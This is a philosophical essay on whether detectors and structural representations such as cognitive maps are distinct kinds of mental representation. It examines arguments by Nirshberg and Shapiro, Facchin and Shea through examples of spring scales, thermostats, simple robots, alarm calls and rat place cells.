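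The diagnosis works best against someone who separates maps from detectors by thinking of conscious planning for one and a thermostat for the other. It is weaker against someone who asks whether a system uses the relations among its states. That test could distinguish a groove in a toy car, which might pass, from an oil light, which might fail, even though neither has anything to do with a mind.

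## Nirshberg and Shapiro's argument for a continuum

Morgan compared definitions and concluded that detectors and maps are the same kind of thing. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, cite him approvingly but argue mostly from examples of devices. They describe an indicator as a limiting case of a structural representation, roughly as a circle is a limiting case of an ellipse. On this view, a structural representation need not be an indicator, so their argument doesn't need the causal link that Morgan took from Gallistel, and the groove in Ramsey's toy car doesn't count against it.

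### A row of spring scales

Nirshberg and Shapiro describe a scale with a spring, spring1, that stretches by 1 cm for each whole gram on the hook and doesn't move in between. Weights of 1.2 g and 1.7 g therefore stretch it to the same length. The curvature of a bimetallic strip, by contrast, changes with every change in temperature.

Spring1 still has a homomorphism with weight, because a weight that is at least as heavy as another always stretches the spring at least as far. Nirshberg and Shapiro think this is enough for structural resemblance, and that a scale that uses this resemblance represents weight. A digital watch also moves in jumps, and nobody denies that it represents relations between times. The scale is less precise than one with an ordinary spring, but it may be precise enough to weigh potatoes.

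Spring2 stretches by 1 cm for every 2 g, so it is the same length under 3 g as under 2 g. Spring4, spring8 and spring16 are coarser still. The last spring in the series, springN, has only two lengths and doesn't stretch until the load reaches 100 kg. It works as a switch, and it meets Dretske's definition of an indicator because the probability that the load is under 100 kg is 1 given the short length, and the probability that it is 100 kg or more is 1 given the long length.

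Yet springN preserves the relation "is at least as heavy as" in the same way that spring1 does. Nirshberg and Shapiro see no reason to grant a structural resemblance to all the other springs and deny it to this one. They compare springN to a map of Madison that shows only the surrounding lakes, which is still a map of Madison even though it leaves out every street.

Mutual information gives one way to measure what each spring loses. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Nirshberg and Shapiro's, suppose that every weight from 0 up to just under 128 g is equally likely. A spring that moves every k grams, where k is a power of two, has 128/k possible lengths, each with probability k/128. Since the weight fixes the length, the spring carries

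I = log₂(128/k)

bits of information about the weight, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Spring1 has 128 lengths and carries 7 bits. Each time the step doubles, the number of lengths halves and the spring loses one bit, until at k = 64 it has two lengths and carries 1 bit. Going from four lengths to two costs no more than going from 128 to 64. If the step doubles again, the spring never moves within this range and carries no information at all.

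The objection that a switch fails to preserve the stricter relation "is heavier than" applies to spring1 as well. SpringN has the same length under loads of 60 kg and 90 kg, and spring1 has the same length under loads of 1.2 g and 1.7 g. The later springs in the row are only coarser.

### Two arguments from parity

Defenders of structural representation often say that it solves two problems that indicators cannot. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that structural representations and indicators handle these problems equally well or equally badly.

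One problem is to explain how a state's content can affect what the state does. Suppose an experimenter uses an electrode to make the frog's cell fire when no fly is present. The tongue shoots out anyway, so the cell's connection with flies seems to contribute nothing. O'Brien thinks resemblance does better, because the curvature of a thermostat's strip mirrors the temperature, and an engineer only has to connect the strip to the furnace in the right way to make use of this. Nirshberg and Shapiro put the strip through the same test as the cell. If the strip is glued to a material that keeps its shape, its curvature no longer mirrors the temperature, but the furnace still responds to the curvature. The resemblance then seems to contribute as little as the cell's connection with flies.

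Gładziejewski and Miłkowski avoid this difficulty by asking what explains success rather than behaviour. A thermostat with a glued strip will overheat the room or leave it cold. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree, and point out that the frog with the electrode catches nothing. In both cases, if the vehicle stays the same but no longer corresponds to the world, the behaviour stays the same but no longer succeeds. They add that explaining success does not by itself show that content explains it, and that both sides still need to show this.

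The comparison with the strip is fair to O'Brien, who treats the strip as a structural representation. It is less effective against Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who regard a thermostat as a detector and could say that Nirshberg and Shapiro have compared two detectors. The glue also breaks both the correlation between each shape and its temperature and the match between the order of the shapes and the order of the temperatures, so we can't tell from the overheated room which of these the thermostat depended on. A street map would make a better comparison. If a town moved its streets overnight, a visitor with yesterday's map would make the same turns and get lost. But the visitor would fail because the arrangement of the streets no longer matched the map, and the frog's failure has nothing to do with arrangement.

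The other problem is how a representation comes to have one definite content, such as "fly" rather than "fly or pellet". This problem arises for maps and strips too, since a coarse map of Madison might also fit an amusement park, and a strip's curvature might mirror pressure as well as temperature.

Nirshberg and Shapiro give the defender of resemblance two options. The first, which they associate with the philosopher Robert Cummins, is to accept that a vehicle represents everything it resembles. It would then be hard to explain the thermostat's behavior by saying that the strip represents temperature, since the strip would represent pressure just as much. The second is to say that use narrows down the content, as O'Brien does when he says that a system's dispositions to behave tie its vehicles to a particular domain. But Dretske also relied on use to narrow down content. A strip inside a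 washing machine won't keep a room warm, however well it mirrors the temperature, because nothing in the machine uses it for heating.

Nirshberg and Shapiro take these shared problems as a sign that indicators and structural representations are of one kind. The problems could also arise because correlations and structural matches are both very common, so any theory that starts from either needs something else to select the ones that matter. Two different kinds of representation could share that need and still work in different ways. The parity arguments therefore weaken the claim that maps are better representations than detectors more than they weaken the claim that the two are different.

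### A key for the scrambled thermostat

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's scrambled strip seems to control the furnace without resembling anything. Nirshberg and Shapiro suggest that if the strip's states regulate the furnace correctly, they do stand in the same relations to one another as temperatures do, but an observer needs the right "key" to see the resemblance. The consumer supplies the key, because the relations that matter are the ones it exploits.

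Their example simplifies an idea of the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, who called some mental images "quasi-pictorial". A sheet of visual cortex contains 16 cells, each of them on or off:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 4** | off | off | off | off |
| **y = 3** | off | on | on | off |
| **y = 2** | off | on | on | off |
| **y = 1** | off | off | off | off |

The four cells that are on form a square. If we put all 16 cells in a single row, going up the column x = 1, then up the column x = 2, and so on, the cells that are on become the 6th, 7th, 10th and 11th, which don't look like a square. But the row carries the same information, and here the key is short. The cell directly above a given cell now comes one place after it, and the cell directly to the right comes four places after it. A process that follows these rules can recover the square. Nirshberg and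 Shapiro add that the cells could be scattered across the cortex, as long as the processes that read them treated them in the right way. Conversely, a system that took "above" to mean "diagonal to" might read the original sheet as showing a diamond.

Artiga makes a related point about real cortex. In V1, cells that respond to neighbouring points in the visual field lie close together. One hypothesis is that this layout saves energy, because such cells tend to be strongly connected to one another and long connections use more energy. If that is the only reason for the layout, moving some of the cells without changing their connections or the points they respond to would leave the person's vision just as good. Artiga concludes that, in that case, the layout would not make V1 a structural representation on his stricter definition. Nirshberg and Shapiro can agree with him that one can't tell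 from how a layout looks which relations a system uses.

The reply is convincing for the row of cells but much less so for the thermostat. The row has regular relations of its own, "next" and "four places later", which match "above" and "to the right of". A scrambled strip may have no comparable relations, and its key may be just a list that pairs each shape with a temperature, like the list that gave the digital thermostat its homomorphism.

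The thermostat also probably does not contain the whole key. Suppose it is meant to keep a room at 20 °C. Its switch only has to sort the strip's shapes into those that turn the furnace on and those that turn it off. It need not treat 33 °C as closer to 34 °C than to 21 °C, since the furnace is off at all three. An engineer who knew only how the switch treated each shape could work out which shapes went with a cold room, but not the order of temperatures within either group. The consumer therefore supplies only enough of the key to recover a resemblance with two values. Nirshberg and Shapiro could accept this, since springN has only two values, but their case would then depend on the springs.

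### What the springs leave open

Two things can differ in kind even if a smooth series of cases connects them. Repeatedly halving the number of sides of a regular 128-sided polygon gives polygons with 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 sides, all of which enclose an area. Halving once more leaves two straight sides, which enclose nothing. Nirshberg and Shapiro therefore also need to claim that nothing relevant to structural representation is lost as the number of states falls to two.

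Something does disappear. To say that one shape of a strip is closer to a second than to a third, one needs at least three shapes. In the illustration with weights up to 128 g, the number of ways to pick three lengths from n is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6:

| Step | Possible lengths | Bits carried | Sets of three lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 128 | 7 | 341,376 |
| 2 g | 64 | 6 | 41,664 |
| 4 g | 32 | 5 | 4,960 |
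| 8 g | 16 | 4 | 560 |
| 16 g | 8 | 3 | 56 |
| 32 g | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 64 g | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two lengths still have an order, but neither can lie between two others, and there is no second gap to compare with the first. One can only swap a switch's two states, not scramble them as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski scrambled the strip.

Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, draws a line at about this point, between indicators with a range of states and indicators with only two. He says that an indicator with a range of states, such as a thermometer, has a "structural space" because the order among its states matches the order among the states it indicates. He doesn't apply the term to a two-state indicator, such as a garage door's infrared sensor. There he finds a different match, between when the sensor switches on and off and when something comes and goes in front of it. But he builds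 the restriction to graded indicators into his account of a structural space, so the restriction doesn't show that what a switch lacks is important.

Whether the order among the spring's lengths matters depends on the consumer, and the series of scales provides little information about the consumer. A grocer might stick a price label beside each length the spring can reach and charge whatever is on the label. If someone reassigned the lengths among the weights and moved the labels to match, the prices would still be right. The grocer's method doesn't use the order among the lengths, whether the scale contains spring1 or a switch.

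A spice seller might put an empty 20 g jar on the scale, add 30 g of spice, and charge for the extra stretch. With spring1 she charges for 30 g. With spring8 the scale makes two jumps for the empty jar and six for the full one, so she charges for 32 g. With spring64 the scale doesn't move, so she charges nothing. In all three cases she relies on differences between lengths, which become less useful as the springs get coarser.

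For the spice seller, then, there is a gradual decline of the sort Nirshberg and Shapiro describe. But she differs from the grocer with every spring, including the finest. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski never said that a structural representation must have many states. They distinguish structural representations from indicators by what success depends on, so varying only the number of states can't remove the distinction.

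Nirshberg and Shapiro agree with Shea that vervet monkeys make no use of the relations among their alarm calls, and that the set of calls is therefore not a structural representation. But they maintain that each call is itself a structural representation, because it resembles the presence of a particular predator. They argue that if individual indicators didn't resemble anything, how a system could learn from them would be as mysterious as how someone could learn the future from tea leaves. But a reliable correlation is enough to explain this. A driver can learn from an oil light because it comes on when the pressure is low. One could call this correlation a resemblance, and Nirshberg and Shapiro do hold that the correspondences between indicators and what they indicate are homomorphisms of a sort. Their opponents can accept that wording and still ask whether a system also relies on relations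 among several states.

It is also unclear whether the series of springs extends to maps. If the difference in degree depends on how many levels a device can distinguish, a laboratory thermometer with a thousand readings is closer to a detailed street map than a sketch of three villages is. That seems wrong, because the sketch, like the street map, shows how places lie in relation to one another. A map's parts are all present at once, whereas a spring has only one length at a time. Removing a street map's symbols one by one would eventually leave a single dot, which wouldn't switch on or off in response to events in the town.

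## Facchin's argument that some detectors meet every condition set for maps

If detectors and maps are as similar as Morgan and Nirshberg and Shapiro believe, one could conclude either that both are representations or that neither is. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues for something close to the second conclusion. He claims that some detectors meet even the strictest conditions proposed for structural representations. Since he takes detectors to be mere causal relays, he infers that meeting those conditions isn't enough to make something a representation.

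Facchin considers Gładziejewski's four conditions the strictest: structural resemblance, action guidance, decouplability and error detection. His example of a relay is the firing pin of a gun. He uses a looser definition of indication, which he finds in Dretske's later writings and on which, roughly, V indicates T when Pr(T | V) > Pr(T). If the pin is touching the cartridge, someone is more likely to have pulled the trigger, and gunmakers use pins because of this link. So the pin has the function of indicating the trigger's position. Yet few people would say that a gun contains a representation of its trigger.

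### A match in time

Facchin thinks every detector meets the resemblance condition, for much the same reason as Morgan. It is harder to show that a detector uses a resemblance.

Facchin accepts Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's point about the scrambled thermostat, but he says the thermostat also needs a match in timing. If the room goes from cool to mild to hot, the strip has to go through the corresponding states in the same order and with the same intervals between them. If it enters its "hot" state while the room is only mild, the furnace will do the wrong thing. He concludes that any system that relies on a detector exploits at least this match.

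Facchin also argues that nothing could be a detector unless some of its relations matched those of its target. If none matched, not even relations in time, the target could be in any state whenever the detector was in a given state. Pr(T | V) would then equal Pr(T), so V would not indicate T.

Facchin applies the same idea to Shea's vervet monkeys. Shea imagined that higher-pitched alarm calls went with taller predators, and said that the monkeys did not use this match because they responded to each call separately. Facchin replies that they do rely on a match in time, between the order of the calls and the order in which predators arrive, because monkeys die when the two orders differ.

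Facchin's argument shows that a detector's timing matches its target's timing whenever the detector indicates reliably, but it doesn't show that success depends on this match. If the vervets gave every call exactly one hour late, the calls would still come in the same order as the predators and at the same intervals, so the match in timing would be perfect. The monkeys would still die, because they need to hear the right call while the predator is there. That is a correlation between a call and a predator, not a relation among calls.

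Facchin anticipates the objection that indication, not structural similarity, explains a detector's success. He answers that indication is a case of structural similarity. But the late calls keep the similarity in timing and lose the useful correlation, so structural similarity can occur without indication. He is more convincing when he says that excluding relations in time from structural resemblance would be arbitrary. Some devices do use these relations, such as the storm alarm that compares the current air pressure with an earlier reading, though a simple thermostat makes no such comparison.

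### Robots out of contact

The other two conditions seem harder for a detector to meet. A thermometer shut off from the air, for example, stops indicating the air's temperature. In response, Facchin describes a series of robots, each with a detector further removed from its target than the last.

Facchin starts with a vehicle designed by Valentino Braitenberg. It has two light sensors at the front, and each drives the wheel on the opposite side. When a lamp shines from one side, its light reaches only one sensor, so only one wheel turns and the vehicle swings round to face the lamp. The unlit sensor contributes by not turning its wheel. However, the lit sensor is still in contact with the lamp.

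DidaBots, built in the 1990s to gather cubes into clusters, have sensors at the sides but none that can detect a cube straight ahead. A robot that runs into a cube pushes it until a side sensor detects another cube, then turns away and leaves the first cube near the second. While it is pushing, none of its sensors is in contact with a cube. Facchin counts this as decoupling in the weak sense, because the robot itself is still touching the cube.

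For the strong sense, Facchin uses a robot whose control network Inman Harvey and colleagues produced by artificial evolution. The robot had to keep a moving target in view, and when it lost the target, it spun round until the target was in view again. One unit in the network, a touch sensor, started the spinning by feeding its own noisy output back into itself. So a detector, driven by a cause inside the robot, set off behaviour directed at a target with which the robot as a whole had no contact.

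These sensors affect behaviour while their targets are absent, but they don't stand in for those targets. A DidaBot would drive straight ahead whether or not it was pushing a cube. The spinning robot spins regardless of where its target is. The groove in Ramsey's toy car is different because it steers the car left where the road bends left.

Facchin's example of error detection is a robot that Simon Bovet described in 2007. Its controller has a separate network for each sense and for movement. In each network, one group of units registers the current input, and another registers the input that would normally go with what the rest of the robot is doing. When the robot moves forward, for example, the second group in the visual network registers an expanding scene. A third group registers the difference between the current and expected inputs, and these differences drive the motors. In experiments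 by Bovet and Rolf Pfeifer, the robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze by turning towards the side where it had felt a cue.

Facchin says that the receptors in this robot meet all four conditions together. They have the match in timing that he attributes to every detector, they guide the robot, and some of them register errors. At the start of each trial the reward is in another arm of the maze, out of causal contact with the robot, and the search begins because of a mismatch built into the network that monitors the battery.

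But the conditions don't clearly concern the same target. The receptors match things such as touch, movement and battery level, the robot is out of contact with the reward, and the errors are differences between expected and actual inputs. A street map can resemble the layout of a town, guide someone through it and be corrected when it gets the layout wrong. Facchin credits the receptors as a group with meeting the conditions, and doesn't identify one vehicle that does all of this for the maze.

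### The capacitor

Facchin's imaginary example avoids this problem. It begins with an ordinary optical smoke detector on the ceiling of a building. Smoke deflects a beam of light onto a sensitive surface, which closes a switch and sounds an alarm. Fires in this building also produce heavy toxic fumes that never reach the ceiling and stay near the floor after the fire is out.

The solution is to put a capacitor, which stores electric charge, between the switch and the alarm. It charges while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing for a while. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more charge, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes even though the fumes never touch the device.

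So far the capacitor matches its target in timing, guides the alarm and is out of contact with the target. To add error detection, Facchin gives the device a timer that starts when the detector registers smoke and silences the alarm when it runs out. A strip of two metals stops the timer if the air gets hot. If the air doesn't get hot, there was probably no fire, and the timer runs out, so the device corrects its own false alarm. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, but Facchin says that it is only acting as a battery and that one can understand the whole device without mentioning representation.

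Facchin considers the reply that the capacitor is a very simple structural representation. He answers that adding the timer and strip made no difference to how the capacitor works, so if it wasn't a representation before, it isn't one now. This is not conclusive, because what something represents, or whether it represents at all, can depend on what surrounds it. For example, putting a scale beside a column of mercury can make the column represent temperature without changing how it rises.

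The capacitor is also more like a model than the word "battery" suggests. Suppose a fire leaves eight times the safe level of fumes and the ventilation halves them every 10 minutes (these numbers are not Facchin's). The room is safe after half an hour. If the charge starts at eight times the level at which the alarm stops, and also halves every 10 minutes, the alarm stops at the right moment. If weaker ventilation took 20 minutes to halve the fumes, the room would need an hour, and the alarm would stop half an hour too early. The device works because its charge falls in step with the fumes. A defender of structural representation could reasonably say that this is a small model of the room. Facchin could reply that the word "model" adds nothing to an explanation in terms of charge and ventilation, but he could say the same about the groove in the toy car.

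### Raising detectors or lowering maps

Artiga points out a tension between three claims: that structural representations are clear cases of representation, that detectors are not, and that detectors are structural representations. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski deny that detectors are structural representations. Morgan accepts that they are, and treats detectors as clear cases of representation, like maps. Facchin accepts it for at least some detectors, but holds that maps are no clearer cases of representation than detectors.

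If some detectors meet the conditions for structural representation, one could conclude either that these detectors are representations or that the conditions are too weak. The first conclusion also requires the premise that anything that meets the conditions is a representation, while the second requires the premise that no detector is a representation. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on which extra premise is more plausible.

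Facchin mostly takes his extra premise from earlier writers. They worried that if detectors were representations, thermostats and firing pins would be too, and that the notion of representation would then no longer be specifically psychological or explain anything. But firing pins and simple thermostats don't detect their own errors or work when out of contact with their targets, so a detector that does both could be a representation even if they are not.

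Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, reply in this way. They grant Facchin's examples for the sake of argument and say that a defender of structural representations can accept a few elaborate receptors as representations without making the notion trivial, because a single neuron that fires at a stimulus would still not qualify. They also suggest that the four conditions are too coarse, since the match in timing that every receptor has is much weaker than whatever allows an animal to weigh up routes it hasn't taken. They admit that nobody has yet said exactly what the stronger match is.

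Treating detectors as representations on these grounds assumes that meeting the conditions set for maps is enough to make something a representation, and that premise needs support too. A street map is plainly a representation, but it has a human reader. Grabarczyk, in *Między receptorem a interpretatorem* (Polish for "between receptor and interpreter"), argues that Gładziejewski's account of models is still too liberal and that it is hard to tell his "consumer" from an interpreter. If a map needs an interpreter, the comparison with street maps won't show that anything in a brain is a representation. Gładziejewski, in *Mechaniczne reprezentacje strukturalne i niemechanistyczna psychologia potoczna?*, answers by clarifying the distinction between interpreting a representation and consuming one. He still holds that, among representations that belong to parts of a mind rather than the whole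 person, only structural ones clearly meet Ramsey's challenge.

Facchin doubts that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test, whether accuracy helps to cause success, is enough to identify representations. A gun is less reliable the less closely its firing pin's position corresponds to the trigger's, but that doesn't make the pin a representation. He adds that some people seem to do better because their beliefs about the future are too optimistic, and those inaccurate beliefs are surely representations. Rupert would distinguish neurons from firing pins because neurons take part in distinctively cognitive processing. Facchin finds this too vague, and notes that predictive coding, now a prominent idea about the brain, began as a way of compressing data.

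Perhaps Ramsey's challenge is at fault. Facchin accepts that we would suspect the challenge if every kind of representation failed it, but he says he has shown only that structural representations fail it. Input–output representations, which stand for the numbers a system computes with, might still meet it. And if nothing met it, a philosopher who already doubted that brains contain representations could accept the result.

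Artiga instead concludes from the overlap that a structural match probably isn't what makes the clear cases of representation clear, since marginal cases use one too. A better explanation would be something that only the clear cases have, such as the ability to reason about absent things. He presents this as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. On this view, the rat's cognitive map can still count as a representation without the thermostat counting as one, but one could no longer say that the map represents because it exploits structure.

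### What "some" leaves open

Facchin's robots and capacitor would show at most that some detectors meet all four conditions. The frog's bug detector, taken as a single cell, does not meet them all, because it cannot register its own mistakes. Some vehicles would then be only detectors, some, like the groove, would be only structural representations, and a few would be both. The two kinds could overlap in this way and still be distinct, just as cars and boats are distinct even though some cars are amphibious.

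The match in timing would threaten the distinction more, because Facchin attributes it to every detector and says that every system with a detector exploits it. But the late alarm calls suggest that such systems depend on correlation instead. Facchin also allows that some structural similarities involve no indication. According to Maley, Facchin has since argued that philosophers use the label "structural" for at least four types of representation, and that very little can be said about them in general.

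His conclusion about status is also narrower than the claim that maps are mere relays. If a capacitor meets the four conditions without representing anything, the conditions are not sufficient for representation, but a rat's map that meets them could still be a representation for some further reason. Facchin sees no obvious candidate for a fifth condition, and warns that adding one might make the account so strict that nothing in cognitive science satisfies it.

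## Correlation and structure as two separate grounds of content

A vehicle can correlate with its target and also share its structure, and a system might still depend on only one of these facts. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, builds a theory of content on this possibility. He holds that each relation can help a system do something, and that each can give a vehicle its content when the system's success depends on it. On this view, the thing to find out about a device is which relation it uses, and the answer may be both. (The theory covers simple, non-conscious processes. Shea leaves aside beliefs, desires and conscious states.)

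### What counts as success

Shea calls an outcome a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and across a range of circumstances. Second, the system must tend to produce it because natural selection favoured it, the system learned it from feedback, or producing it helped an organism to survive. Deliberate design can take the place of this history, but then the content depends partly on the designer's mind.

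His toy example is a machine that runs along a workbench to a charging point. One internal state, r, varies with the machine's position, and another, t, varies with the position of the charger. The machine computes

δ = t − r

and sets its velocity according to δ, so that it stops when δ reaches zero. If someone pushes it along the bench, it returns. Reaching the charger also keeps the machine running, which helps to explain why it is still there to be observed. If noise in the sensor makes r wrong and the machine stops in the wrong place, Shea can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresented its position.

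Shea then imagines a similar machine that an earthquake assembled by chance. Until it has recharged at least once, stopping at one place is no more a success than stopping at another, so its states have no content. This is an odd result, since the two machines could work in exactly the same way, but he accepts it.

With the robustness condition, he can answer Facchin's firing-pin objection to structural representations. A gun fires by the same steps every time, and describing the pin as a representation reveals no pattern beyond those steps. The machine on the bench reaches its charger from many starting points, and a single description in terms of its distance from the charger covers them all.

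### Correlational information

An item a in state F carries correlational information about another item b's being in state G if

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb).

This is close to the looser definition of indication that Facchin uses, but it also counts states that make a condition less likely, since an animal can use a sign that no predator is near.

Correlations of this sort are everywhere, and some are useless for predicting new cases. Shea therefore calls correlational information exploitable only if, for a single underlying reason, Fa raises the probability of Gb throughout some region, such as a place, period or population, or lowers it throughout that region. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of a harmful bacterium. Someone who falls ill after eating green meat might then avoid leaves of the same shade. If those leaves happen to contain a plant toxin, avoiding them protects the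 person, but only by luck, because the shade correlates with harm for a different reason in leaves than in meat.

A whole range of states can carry exploitable information too. Someone who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings matches the age in years can date a 42-ring tree without having seen one before. The fruit fly's thermosensors could work this way, whether or not anything in the fly compares one level of activity with another.

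Each state still has many correlations, and Shea has to say which one provides its content. He chooses the one that explains the performance of the task function without relying on a further correlation, and calls this unmediated explanatory information. The frog's cell, for example, correlates with small dark things and also with nutritious flying objects. An explanation of the cell's evolution that uses the first correlation has to add that small dark things near frogs are often nutritious. The second needs no such addition, so it is the better candidate for the content. Shea allows that several descriptions may do equally well, in which case the content is indeterminate between them.

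### Structural correspondence

For the other relation, let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between them if some function f pairs each vehicle with a thing in such a way that, for every pair of vehicles,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In Shea's definition, the function maps vehicles to things in the world, whereas in the earlier examples of coarse maps it mapped towns to dots. Each vehicle can therefore stand for only one thing, though two vehicles can stand for the same thing. The map on which towns A and B shared a dot fits this definition only if the dot stands for the pair of towns taken as a single place.

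Structural matches are easy to find. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The Survey of India was still a huge achievement because it produced maps on which readers could easily see distances that matched the distances on the ground that mattered to the colonial government.

A structural correspondence is exploitable, on his account, if it meets a condition at each end:

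- Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V.
- H, and the things it relates, matter to the system's task functions.

V must also exist independently of how the system reacts to its vehicles. Otherwise a table listing a separate reaction for each vehicle would create a relation among the vehicles just by treating some of them alike. Shea had already argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that many clear isomorphisms play no part in how the representations are used, and that an isomorphism can help determine content only if it is usable. If an exploitable correspondence helps explain how a system performs its task functions, without relying on a further correspondence, then V holding between two vehicles represents H holding between the corresponding things.

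Shea's notion of structural representation is demanding, since the relation among the vehicles must itself represent something. But a representation can meet this requirement without getting its content from the structural correspondence. Shea's example is a list of names whose font sizes stand, by stipulation, for the heights of the people named. The list is a structural representation, but its content comes from the stipulation.

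### Three alarm calls

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are usually higher than snakes, so the relation "higher than" holds for the pairs

(eagle, leopard), (leopard, snake), (eagle, snake).

Anyone can now define a relation V among the calls by listing the matching pairs:

(eagle call, leopard call), (leopard call, snake call), (eagle call, snake call).

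The match is perfect, but it doesn't help the monkeys. A vervet that hears the eagle call responds to its sound without comparing it with the other two calls. Shea concludes that the monkeys exploit three correlations and no structural correspondence. If all callers and listeners swapped the eagle and leopard calls, the monkeys would be just as safe.

Nirshberg and Shapiro claim that each call is nevertheless a structural representation. Their claim needs more detail, because a single call has no relation to itself that could mirror much structure. The natural way to develop it is to treat the call and silence as two states. The call corresponds to a leopard nearby, and silence to no leopard nearby. The order "at least as loud as" then matches the order "at least as many leopards as", much as the two lengths of Nirshberg and Shapiro's coarsest spring match two ranges of weight.

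Shea's definition excludes this reading. It requires the parts of a structural representation to be used together in a single episode of behaviour, as two dots on a map are when someone plans a journey between them. A call on one day and silence on the next are separate signs, and the monkeys don't need the relation between them to decide what to do.

Heemskerk and Piccinini point out in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* that Shea's definition is stricter than Gallistel's, which doesn't require the relation among the vehicles to have content of its own. By Gallistel's definition, a call and silence are a better candidate for a structural representation, and the disagreement starts to look like one about definitions.

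It is still hard to see what the resemblance would explain. If one monkey gave the leopard call at random, the mapping from call to leopard and from silence to no leopard would preserve the same order as before, because it pairs types of state regardless of when they occur. Yet the call would no longer be useful. Nirshberg and Shapiro could reply that the resemblance must hold on each occasion, but then it would be the same thing as the correlation.

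### One rat, two relations

Both relations seem to matter for the rat's place cells. If a lever in one corner of a box delivers food, a rat could learn to press it whenever the cell for that corner fires. The rat would then be using only a correlation, and it wouldn't matter how that cell was connected to the others.

Place cells do have connections, however, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Shea takes recordings of these cells to suggest that rats use the connections to choose short routes. The following illustration is not his. A rat is at place A and the food is at place T. From the cell for A, activity can reach the cell for T by two chains:

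- A → B → C → T
- A → D → E → F → T

If every link corresponds to about the same distance, the chain with three links corresponds to the shorter route, and the rat should go through B and C. The rat gets this information from the links, because the relation "activates" among cells matches the relation "is near" among places. No cell carries it by correlating with its own place.

The two relations can also fail separately. If the cell for D fires while the rat is at A, the rat plans a route from the wrong starting point, even though every link is accurate. If a link connects the cell for B directly to the cell for T although a wall separates those places, the rat may be right about where it is and still run into the wall.

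Shea can treat the two relations as different in kind because they connect different things. A correlation connects the state of a vehicle with a condition, while a structural correspondence connects a relation between vehicles with a relation between the things they represent. Each varies by degree: a correlation gets stronger or weaker as the probabilities change, and a structural correspondence gets more or less accurate as the two relations match better or worse. A place cell that fires within 5 cm of a spot instead of 30 cm is a more precise detector, but that doesn't link it to any other cell. One cell can still take part in both relations, so dividing the contents of a brain into detectors and maps would put the same cell in both groups.

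Even using a relation between two vehicles does not always amount to structural representation. When someone looks at a cup, one signal in the brain correlates with the angle of the left eye and another with the angle of the right. The difference between the signals grows as the cup gets closer, so the brain could use it to guide the hand. Shea says this difference represents the distance of the cup, which is not a relation between the things the two signals represent. The difference is therefore another case of correlation. The storm alarm that compares two readings of air pressure seems to be a case of structural representation, since the difference between its readings stands for a difference between the pressures they represent.

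### Does structure need an anchor?

One objection is that correlation alone gives the links their content in the rat too. The rat built up the links by moving around, so a link raises the probability that two places are close together. Shea agrees that links usually carry correlational information but denies that this gives them their content. To illustrate correspondence without correlation, he uses Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Somebody who noticed the likeness could use the trail to compare the gap between Churchill's eyes with the length of his nose. A repeating cycle of ten brain states might likewise happen to match ten stages in the life of a plant, and a brain could come to use the cycle to work out the times between stages. Both cases are imaginary, so they show that correspondence could exist without any correlation,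 but not that it ever does.

A more serious objection is that a structure may need correlation to tie it to one target. In Shea's account of the rat, the links determine which relations the map represents, but correlation determines which places stand in those relations. Suppose a rat has four place cells, one for each corner of a square room, and we know only how the cells are linked. Eight assignments of cells to corners preserve every distance (four rotations of the square and four reflections). If a correlation ties one cell to its corner, two assignments remain. If another correlation ties a second cell to a neighbouring corner, only one remains, which also settles the content of the other two cells. An irregular room might allow only one assignment even without these correlations, but the same cells would fit any other room with the same plan.

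Shea replies that a vehicle can get its content from structure alone. A new place cell with no sensitivity to location could represent a place because of its links to other cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map can represent a village because of its position relative to London. This is right about single cells and dots, but the other cells already correlate with places, and the map already has a label for London. The examples show that some parts of a structure can have content without correlations of their own, but they leave open whether a whole structure could have content without any correlations.

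Shea finds two correlations even in Robert Cummins's driverless car, which might seem to be such a structure. The car is much like Ramsey's toy car, but it has a slotted card instead of a groove, and a pin that runs along the slot turns the wheels. The pin's starting point has to correlate with the car's starting point, and the turning of the cogs on the rear axle has to correlate with the distance travelled. Given those correlations, the car depends on the match between distances along the card and distances along the track to keep the pin in the right place. Shea adds that if the car constantly detected its position and moved the pin accordingly, it would no longer exploit that match. The card would then be more like a list of steering instructions, one for each place.

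An anchor need not be a correlation. The person who notices the ant's trail connects it with Churchill by recognising him. A rat's task function also narrows the target, because the rat gets its food in this maze and not in a distant one with the same layout. Still, a rat that couldn't tell where it was in the maze would have little use for an accurate map of it. The objection is therefore right, to a considerable extent, about how working systems connect their structures to the world, but it doesn't show that structural content is really correlational. Even with all four cells tied to their corners, a rat that plans a route needs the links to represent how those corners are arranged.

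### Other ways to divide the work

If correlation usually determines which things a structure is about, one might say that it determines content entirely and that structure explains something else. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argues that some theories usually treated as rivals are complementary, because one explains a representation's content and another explains the functional role that makes it a representation. On this proposal, indication determines the content, and structure enables the representation to play its role, as when an animal works something out by using an internal map in place of its surroundings. Ramsey thinks the proposal clarifies cases such as the maps in the hippocampus.

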